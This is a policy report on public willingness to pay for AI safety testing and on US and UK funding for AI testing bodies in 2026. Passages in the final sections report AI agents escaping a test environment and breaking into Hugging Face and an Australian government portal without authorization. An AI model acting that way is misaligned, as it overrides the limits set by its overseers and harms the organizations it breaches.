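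Researchers studying beliefs about the end of the world asked survey respondents whether they would support "extreme action" against global risks, including devoting 10% of US GDP to a risk, according to IFLScience. That would be about $8,500 per person each year. But the other extreme actions were martial law and overthrowing the government, so the answers probably reflect support for drastic measures more than willingness to pay.

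The sums under discussion for AI testing are far smaller. The $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI would cost each of the roughly 130 million US households about 65 cents a year. Few voters would refuse to pay that if they thought the testing was useful. The $50 billion implied by the corrected version of Jones's rough estimate would cost about $385 per household. A survey of willingness to pay would be much more informative at that price.

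### How economists measure willingness to pay

The standard survey method is contingent valuation. Researchers describe a program, explain what it would achieve and how people would pay for it, name a price, and ask for a yes or no vote. They randomly assign different prices to different people. Suppose they described a national AI testing program, funded by a yearly tax on each household, and got these invented results:

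| Yearly tax per household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| $5 | 70% |
| $20 | 55% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 15% |

Support falls to half at about $27, the median willingness to pay. For a cautious estimate of the average, researchers can assume that each household would pay no more than the highest price in the table that it accepted. Then 15% of households would pay $100, 20% would pay $50, 20% would pay $20, 15% would pay $5, and 30% would pay nothing, for an average of $29.75.

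Researchers do not appear to have published a contingent valuation study of what people would pay to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert found that German consumers would pay more for an AI assistant that could explain itself, but not for one that used less energy. People who buy a better assistant get the benefit themselves, whereas a national testing program protects people whether or not they pay.

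The nearest equivalent for AI policy is a choice experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, which varied in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

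People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. This was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference.

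The proposals had no price, so the results can't be converted into money. If they had included one, and every extra $10 a year had made people 4 points less likely to choose a proposal, the 12-point preference for safety would be worth about $30 a year. Adding price as a fourth feature of the experiment would cost little and would fill one of the larger gaps in the evidence.

### Why stated amounts can mislead

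People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and actual payments across 28 studies. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they paid. The average ratio was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps. Respondents can feel generous or please the interviewer by agreeing to a hypothetical payment, without spending anything.

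A second problem is that the amount people say they would pay often barely rises with the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Respondents seem to have named an amount for supporting a good cause, with little regard for how much good it would do.

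Exxon funded the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had a financial interest in discrediting surveys of environmental damage. Defenders of contingent valuation also point out that respondents read that the deaths would amount to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of all the birds. Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably have treated the three cases as nearly the same. Many later studies found that people would pay more for larger benefits, though the increase is often much less than proportional.

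People may offer the same amount for very different reductions in risk, which is a serious problem for AI because the probabilities are small and unfamiliar. A person might offer $50 to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and the same amount to lower it by 1 in 100,000. Since the second reduction is a hundredth the size, the second answer implies that preventing the catastrophe is worth a hundred times as much. A government could justify almost any budget by choosing which reduction to ask about.

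In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended remedies to the US government. It said surveys should ask people to vote at a stated price rather than name a sum, and should remind them that the money would come out of their household budget and that other programs could use it. It also said researchers should show different people versions with larger or smaller benefits, to check that people would pay more for larger ones.

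Economists have since added other remedies. Some warn respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys. Others ask how certain respondents are and count only the most confident yes votes. Respondents also tend to answer more carefully if they believe the results could influence a real decision. Pictures can help when the risks are small. In a 2001 study of car safety by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham, people who saw the risks as an array of dots offered roughly twice as much for twice the reduction, while people who saw no picture offered almost the same amount for either reduction.

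Survey results can come close to those of a real vote when the survey describes a concrete program at a believable price. Robert Johnston found this in a Rhode Island village that was about to hold a binding referendum on a public water supply. But the villagers knew what they would get for their money. A survey about AI testing could describe a laboratory that would test 20 models a year, but nobody could tell respondents how much safer this would make them.

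How a safety measure is described also affects what people think they are buying. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, compared willingness to pay for fewer traffic accidents across different safety measures, and when those measures were described as public or private goods. A survey on AI would need a similar comparison, because people might value a government laboratory and a university grant differently even if both reduced risk equally.

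### What changes support

There is little experimental evidence on how to make an AI safety levy popular, so most of what follows comes from other taxes.

People are generally more willing to accept a tax if its revenue is earmarked. In a Norwegian choice experiment published in 2011, Håkon Sælen and Steffen Kallbekken found that people were much more willing to accept higher fuel taxes if the revenue went to environmental measures. In a 2016 survey of US adults, Matthew Kotchen, Zachary Turk and Anthony Leiserowitz estimated that the average household would pay $177 a year for a carbon tax. Around 80% of respondents supported spending the revenue on clean energy or infrastructure, more than supported returning it through tax cuts. Earmarking may reassure people who don't trust legislators to spend the money well.

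Support has been lower in real votes than in surveys. In June 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 29, which would have added $1 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, mostly to fund research on cancer and other tobacco-related diseases. The tax resembled a safety levy on AI companies in that most voters would not have paid it and the money would have funded research on harm from the taxed product. A poll in March found 67% support. Tobacco companies then spent tens of millions of dollars on the opposing campaign, which argued that the money would be wasted. Support fell to 53% by May, and the measure lost by less than half a percentage point.

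California voters had been more generous in 2004, when 59% approved $3 billion of state borrowing for stem-cell research. That measure imposed no new tax, and no rich industry campaigned against it. A compute levy could face even better-funded opposition than the cigarette tax did, so a lead in early polls would be a poor predictor of the result.

Calling a charge a tax can reduce support for it. In experiments by David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, some people chose between two airline tickets, and the more expensive one included a charge for the flight's carbon emissions. Republicans and independents were less likely to choose that ticket when the charge was called a tax instead of an offset, although the price and purpose were the same. The label made little difference to Democrats. This suggests that a "regulatory assessment" could be easier to pass than an "AI tax" of the same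 size.

It is less clear whether AI testing attracts more support when it is described as a matter of security rather than safety, though the AI Policy Institute's results provide limited evidence.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |

Republicans supported both proposals about equally, while Democrats were less supportive of national security testing. This is weak evidence that emphasizing security loses some Democratic support without gaining Republican support, because the institute asked the same people both questions and the proposals differed in more than their framing. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to read one of two descriptions of the same program, identical except that one says "safety" and the other "security".

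Public response also depends on which harm a message describes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is a problem for supporters of safety research, because concern about jobs and children is also a good argument for spending the money on job training or child protection instead.

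Mentioning an actual AI incident might make the danger seem less abstract, but no good experiment seems to have tested whether it makes people more willing to pay. A 1993 study of insurance suggests that it could. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for life insurance for a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, a vivid danger, but only $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. By the same logic, people might pay more to prevent a repeat of one famous AI accident than to prevent AI accidents of every kind.

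### The votes of November 2026

In an NBC News exit poll of the US midterm elections, 23% of voters said data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in the Free Press Journal, describes the same question as covering both AI and data centers. Under either description, a voter angry about electricity bills could have called the issue crucial without caring about the safety of AI models.

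A separate exit poll found that more than half of voters considered AI data centers a major factor, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Voters can name as many major factors as they like, so these answers measure attention more than priorities. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Neither poll seems to have asked about spending, so any such mandate does not extend to funding.

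Voters also decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers. One widely used count lists 41 measures in ten states, all but one of which went against the industry, and another lists 45. Some were advisory, and others were temporary moratoriums or outright bans. One Kansas measure banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

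These results are weak evidence that people would pay for AI safety research. A vote against a data center doesn't commit the voter to any spending, and many voters expected it to save them money by holding down their utility bills. Blocking a data center also benefits the town itself, which avoids the noise and water use even if the company builds the same center 50 miles away and trains the same model there. Safety research would protect the town no more than it would protect any other place.

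People's own explanations support this reading. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centers in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

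Still, some of the opposition to data centers seems to come from concern about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of voters preferred banning data centers from their community to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow data centers but regulate the AI systems in them. The regulation included job protections as well as safety requirements, so the survey can't show how much of the 19-point drop was due to the safety requirements.

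The exception among the ballot measures was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters heard an estimate of the measure's cost. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The regional chamber of commerce claimed that it would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). That is roughly $320 to $580 per resident. About three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected the measure.

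Factors other than price may have decided the vote. The mayor opposed the measure, and construction of the town's data center had already begun. The organizer of the campaign for the measure complained that the town had described it so badly on the ballot that "even I would've voted no", according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

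## What the congressional record shows about funding AI testing

In June and July 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat and President Trump's science adviser all supported more money for CAISI. Congress had given the center up to $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. No one on the committee voted against the center, but its supporters had not secured a larger budget for it by mid-July.

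| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status in mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | In force |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| IFP, limited center | $26 million | Outside estimate |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Awaiting Congress |
| IFP, fully equipped center | $84 million | Outside estimate |
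| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not introduced |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn |

### How much CAISI needs

IFP built its $84 million estimate from the tasks the administration gave CAISI in the AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the center. It estimated how many people each task would take and what they would cost. Besides the $38.3 million for developing and running tests, it allowed $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would pay for support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing power.

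IFP's $84 million estimate is best treated as rough. It may be too low, because IFP set computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $5.7 million, and AISI has warned that the most informative tests may be expensive. IFP also assumed that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", but AISI's Zero Energy network did not last that long. The estimate could also be too high, since IFP campaigns for a larger CAISI. IFP calls $84 million a minimum in its summary but a maximum in its appendix.

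The administration's request, sent to Congress in April 2026, was close to IFP's estimate for a limited center. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new positions. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and another $5 million to research and published evaluations, including "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of routine adjustments.

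The same administration request would have expanded AI testing but cut the total budget of NIST, which does that testing, by 54%. Two-thirds of the cut would have come from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had requested, but NIST's laboratories would also have lost money.

### The $100 million draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 102 would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) calls this an appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

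The draft would have given CAISI much more to do. The center would have licensed private auditors to check whether developers were managing catastrophic risks, reviewed the auditors' reports and received reports of safety incidents. The draft would also have moved the center out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

Section 102 also includes a federal counterpart to New York's assessment. CAISI's director could charge "reasonable fees" to licensed auditors and large frontier developers, up to the center's costs. The definition of a large frontier developer uses New York's thresholds for compute and revenue. If CAISI cost $100 million and seven developers split the full cost equally, each would owe about $14 million.

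Unlike New York's DIGIT, CAISI could spend these fees without a further appropriation. But the director could choose not to charge fees, and the section would expire three years after enactment. It also lacks the drug fee law's requirement that Congress keep spending a minimum amount of tax money.

### H.R. 9363 and the $20 million ceiling

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on June 18 with Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Science Committee chairman Brian Babin, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

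The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted and then amended, would establish CAISI in law for five years and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would expire about two months into fiscal 2032. The bill includes no fees and gives CAISI no power to regulate. Companies would submit models for testing voluntarily, and no government could use the information they shared to regulate the activities it covered.

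Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts on special salaries. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. The committee adopted three amendments that gave CAISI more work without adding money for it. They cover standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI that does AI research.

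Two unnamed sources told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped larger amendments, because a bill could not authorize more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. They put CAISI's ceiling at $20 million. The rule is probably "Cut-Go", which appears in the House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*. A bill that increases the authorization for an existing program must cut another program to make up for it. There is an exemption for a bill that authorizes no more than one of two amounts:

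- what Congress appropriated for the program in the latest year, which for CAISI was $10 million
- what the House Appropriations Committee approved in its latest spending bill, which would explain the ceiling if that amount was $20 million

Cut-Go applies when House leaders schedule a bill for a vote by the full House, so the Science Committee could still have adopted the $100 million amendment. The sponsors would then have had to find an equally large cut elsewhere or risk never getting a vote by the full House. Cutting a program that was already due to end would not have counted.

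A separate guideline may also have mattered. House Republican leaders are not supposed to use the fast procedure for uncontroversial bills on any bill that would cost more than $100 million without an offsetting cut, although a majority of the party's elected leaders can waive it. CAISI would reach that amount in five years at $20 million a year, or in one year at $100 million a year.

Transformer reported that the ceiling stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match the committee's record of Obernolte offering one. But Babin's explanation at the meeting is consistent with a ceiling. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he suggested that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

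An authorization normally shows appropriators roughly what the specialist committee thinks a program needs. Here the appropriators' own figure seems to have limited the authorization, so the $20 million is poor evidence of what the Science Committee wanted to spend.

### Reasons for paying

Competition with China was prominent in the Republican case. Babin mentioned the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI and linked the bill to protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST's budget officials also gave security reasons. Gates and Szakal said the uses of the new money would include analyzing advanced Chinese models and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

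According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she was motivated to support the larger draft by the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is some evidence that a warning can prompt a legislator to act before a disaster happens. But Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democratic partner, so the announcement helped a project that was already under way.

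Democrats on the committee spoke more directly about risk. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) described CAISI as a bipartisan effort to measure the risks of advanced AI, exchange information and support research. Foushee said the measures would improve the government's ability to test frontier systems.

Supporters outside Congress emphasized standards that help industry. In their April letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories argued that NIST's measurements and technical standards would build public trust and maintain America's technological lead. They used the word "innovation" six times, not counting names, and never used "safety" in the body of the letter.

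Hiring was the most practical reason to give CAISI more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Science Committee in July that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI needed money to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Reasons for holding back

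The case for spending restraint was general, and no member seems to have argued publicly that CAISI in particular was a waste of money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* describes a bill that "right-sizes federal agencies" and spends $670 million less than the year before, a cut of just under 1%.

Spending restraint also doesn't explain how the appropriators divided the money they had. Their bill would have cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. But it set aside $274.6 million in NIST's main research account for local projects that members had requested. That sum would have covered the whole $100 million for CAISI and left $174.6 million for the projects.

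Distrust of regulation affected what legislators would let CAISI do. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. Bullock noted that Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. H.R. 9363 avoided this objection by keeping everything voluntary.

The larger draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The override would probably have covered the New York law that imposes the assessment on developers. Transformer reported that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Bullock supported the $100 million and CAISI's new role but thought the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override.

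The House Democratic Commission on AI also criticized the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Foushee, a co-chair of the commission, helped introduce H.R. 9363 two weeks later, so she evidently opposed the draft for reasons other than its federal testing center. Tying the center's funding to the dispute over state law made the money harder to get. H.R. 9363 leaves out that dispute but has a fifth of the funding.

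Transformer's unnamed sources said some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to Energy, State or Defense, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study the center's location within Commerce, its powers and its funding.

CAISI's independence was also in question. In April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before the administration forced the model offline in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. A legislator could see these events as a reason to strengthen the center or not to pay for tests that officials might ignore. No named member of Congress appears to have cited them as a reason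 to refuse funding.

### Whether dropping "safety" brought more money

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk reported. H.R. 9363 would have changed "Standards" to "Security", although the committee's substitute still has the old name in its table of contents. The administration chose the center's present name later in 2026.

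The legislative language also changed. An earlier bill to establish the center in law, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), referred to the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems in its statement of purpose. The statement of purpose in H.R. 9363 refers only to the research, development and evaluation of AI systems.

The first appropriation after the 2025 renaming was up to $10 million, the same as before. Ten months after the change, the administration asked for $27 million. By then AI models were also more capable and the AI Action Plan had given CAISI more work, so the timing doesn't show how much the new name contributed to the larger request.

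The name may have mattered more for the center's survival. An administration hostile to "AI safety" could have closed an office with that name, and keeping $10 million would then count as a success. The new name also let Republicans and Democrats describe the center's work differently. Babin presented H.R. 9363 as a cybersecurity measure, while *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, listed the same bill under "frontier AI safety".

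Renaming does not appear to have attracted more money in Britain either. AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and eight months later the government's plans showed a small cut in its budget. As in the United States, the renaming may have prevented something worse.

### Lobbying by companies and advocacy groups

The AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and Scale AI endorsed the 2024 bill to put the center into law, as did advocacy groups and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, according to the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

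Supporting a voluntary, taxpayer-funded testing center costs a company little. The company can get expert advice on security flaws, and a government evaluation may reassure its customers. Companies' endorsements in 2024 therefore don't show that they would accept the fees in Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

The 26 organizations that signed the April 2026 letter were a varied group, including the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign. The letter asked Congress to increase funding but named no amount. That probably made it easier for the organizations to agree, but it left appropriators without a target.

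IFP, which signed the letter, made more specific requests elsewhere, asking Congress for larger appropriations and for a law creating a nonprofit NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. It did not expect the foundation to replace public money for CAISI's main work. Gifts from AI companies would also create the conflict of interest that a compulsory fee avoids.

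No major AI company seems to have publicly opposed more money for CAISI. Private opposition would be hard to detect, because US lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed with officials but not which side it took or how much it spent on each.

### What public statements reveal about motives

A speech shows which arguments a politician expects an audience to accept. Babin talked about China and the president's plans to a committee with a Republican majority, while Foushee's office, writing for her constituents, talked about protecting people. Both may have been sincere, or may have had other reasons for supporting the bill, such as its value to a local university or winning a colleague's support on another issue.

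The 29–0 vote is weak evidence of how much funding members would support for CAISI. A member who wanted to give it at most $20 million would have voted for the bill, as would members willing to accept $100 million or $500 million. A recorded vote on Obernolte's amendment would have separated the first member from the other two, but the amendment was withdrawn. The bill was also only an authorization, so members didn't have to take money from another program.

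Obernolte's statements are more convincing because he made them repeatedly and tried to act on them. He had joined an earlier request for another $10 million, put $100 million in the draft, and offered an amendment for the same amount. But he admitted at the June meeting that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

The Science Committee questioned Kratsios about the 2027 budget on July 22, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported, though the administration had requested only $27 million. Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was and that the center would need close to $100 million a year, the same amount he had proposed in June, before the disclosure.

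## Budgets before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. In the United States, where both OpenAI and Hugging Face are based, CAISI was still receiving $10 million a year in November. The incidents probably help explain the British increase, but the American case suggests that they don't reliably increase funding, at least within a few months.

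### The incidents and the budget decisions

The year's first alarm was about an AI model's capabilities rather than an incident. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, cited this finding the same month (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026).

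In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Anthropic disclosed two incidents of its own, and Meta and Google disclosed one each.

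An OpenAI agent also got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The intrusion happened in June but became public only in September. The September date matters more for budgets because legislators can't respond to an incident before they know about it.

On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used on websites, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline temporarily, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Eastern Eye found no reports that anyone had successfully exploited the flaws, so precautions rather than attacks seem to have caused the disruption.

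| Date | Incident or warning | Budget decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | Britain plans £240 million for AISI over four years |
| January 2026 | | Britain announces £210 million for public-sector cybersecurity; US law allows CAISI up to $10 million |
| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals what Mythos can do | Britain announces £90 million for cyber resilience; the White House requests $27 million for CAISI |
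| May 2026 | | House appropriators approve their 2027 bill |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | |
| September 2026 | The Australian intrusion becomes public | |
| October 22, 2026 | PHP flaws lead to worldwide shutdowns | |
| October 24–28, 2026 | | Britain announces £120 million more for AISI and other AI spending |
| November 12, 2026 | | Senate appropriators release their 2027 draft |

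British spending on cybersecurity was rising before any of the 2026 incidents. Labour's £210 million cyber plan followed ordinary cyberattacks in 2025 on the retailers M&S and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, according to City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks*. The Jaguar Land Rover attack caused £1.9 billion of disruption. In April 2026 the UK government (2026) promised another £90 million over three years, through existing schemes, to help businesses and other organizations resist attacks.

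The White House also asked for more money for CAISI before the Hugging Face attack. The request came in the same month as the Mythos news, but agencies usually start preparing budget requests many months ahead, so Mythos is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

### Britain's October package

The Treasury announced its AI package on October 24, four days before the Budget. The items in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) add up to £621 million.

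| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against biological threats | £165 million | 27% |
| National cyber defense | £130 million | 21% |
| AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| AI companies, chip design, economic research, a health prize and local projects | £206 million | 33% |

Some reports put the total above £700 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reaches that figure by including a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and counting £80 million for research and procurement contracts. Reuters reports £60 million for the same contracts.

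Only the AISI money clearly pays for testing frontier models and research on their risks. The biological item includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. The cyber money will pay for AI agents that defend British networks and for a center that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These projects may reduce the damage people do with AI, but they won't make AI models easier to control. Some of the money for procurement contracts will also go to AI security and assurance, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give a separate amount.

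The Budget included a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It also put spending on cyber defenses at £154 million, which probably overlaps with the £130 million announced four days earlier.

The Treasury didn't say how many years AISI's extra £120 million would cover, although it gave a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's £23 million. If the AISI money covers the four years of the existing plan, AISI's average budget will rise from £60 million a year to £90 million. Over three years the new average would be £100 million, and if AISI got all the money in a single year, that year's budget would be £180 million.

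Even the smallest of these increases reverses the earlier plan for a small cut and then a flat budget. The new money adds 50% to the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported from the 2025 spending review. Over three years, the increase alone would be about $53 million a year, more than five times CAISI's budget. But it may not be permanent, and if AISI hires people with money that runs out after three years, it will need another increase to keep them.

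The increase came in a difficult year for public finances. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) projected that the government would pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it had forecast in spring. But £120 million is less than 1% of one year's extra interest, so finding the money didn't require a hard choice.

How much of the package is new depends on whether "new" refers to the money or the plans. techUK concluded that the Budget provided new money for AI security and cyber defense but repackaged existing money for quantum technology. The £60 million for the National Cyber Shield, however, funds a plan that the National Cyber Security Centre had already announced in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). The Hugging Face attack became public two months after that announcement.

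### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in kind, twice what the government is putting in. OpenAI's half is computing resources and credits for using its models, and Anthropic's includes credits, access to models and technical help, according to the news site Arab48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026). The lab will be an independent nonprofit.

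Adding the £200 million to the government's £100 million would exaggerate the lab's resources. Credits are valued at what the company would have charged rather than what the computing costs it. If a company charged £2 for work that cost it £1 to provide, £100 million of credits would cost it £50 million. The lab also can't use credits to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch if the company stops donating credits.

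These gifts create less of a conflict of interest than gifts to AISI would, because the lab's main job is not to supervise AI companies. The gifts are voluntary, and the Treasury's list of measures contains no levy or fee on AI companies, so taxpayers will cover AISI's funding increase even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in the year's incidents.

### Why Britain spent more

Ministers' statements and funding decisions in October are the best evidence that the incidents mattered. On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill so that organizations would report serious incidents and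 near misses. Two weeks later, the Budget funded the unit for rogue agents. The government probably would not have created that unit if AI agents had not been breaking into other organizations' computers.

The PHP flaws are a much less likely cause. The Treasury announced the package two days after the shutdowns, and officials could not have designed a £100 million laboratory and negotiated contributions from two companies in that time. The shutdowns may have made the package easier to defend in public.

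The package's largest item was £165 million for protection against biological threats, but none of the year's four incidents was biological. This spending looks more like preparation for a danger that experts had warned about than a response to the incidents. It counts against the idea that governments pay only after something has gone wrong, although the incidents may have made ministers take other warnings more seriously.

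Several other changes could have raised AISI's budget without any incident. AI models had become more capable, and testing them properly had become more expensive. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury. In September the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, which gave ministers a reason to strengthen the country's own expertise. This was also the first Autumn Budget of a new chancellor, John Healey (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Healey, a former defense secretary, may have cared more about security than the previous chancellor did.

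Britain normally has a Budget every autumn, so the date of the announcement is not evidence of an emergency response, but the schedule doesn't explain the amount. IT Brief UK's *Autumn Budget criticised for vague AI plans & lack of cyber focus* (2025) reported complaints that the previous Autumn Budget's AI plans were vague and that it paid too little attention to cybersecurity. The government's priorities changed between November 2025 and October 2026, and the incidents are one of the more plausible reasons. They are a strong explanation for the £40 million unit, a reasonable one for AISI's £120 million, and a weak one for most of the rest.

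### The House and Senate spending bills

The House wrote its spending bill for fiscal 2027 before the Hugging Face attack. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), printed on April 24, already included the 14% cut to NIST's laboratory funding. The committee included the cut despite the Mythos news earlier that month.

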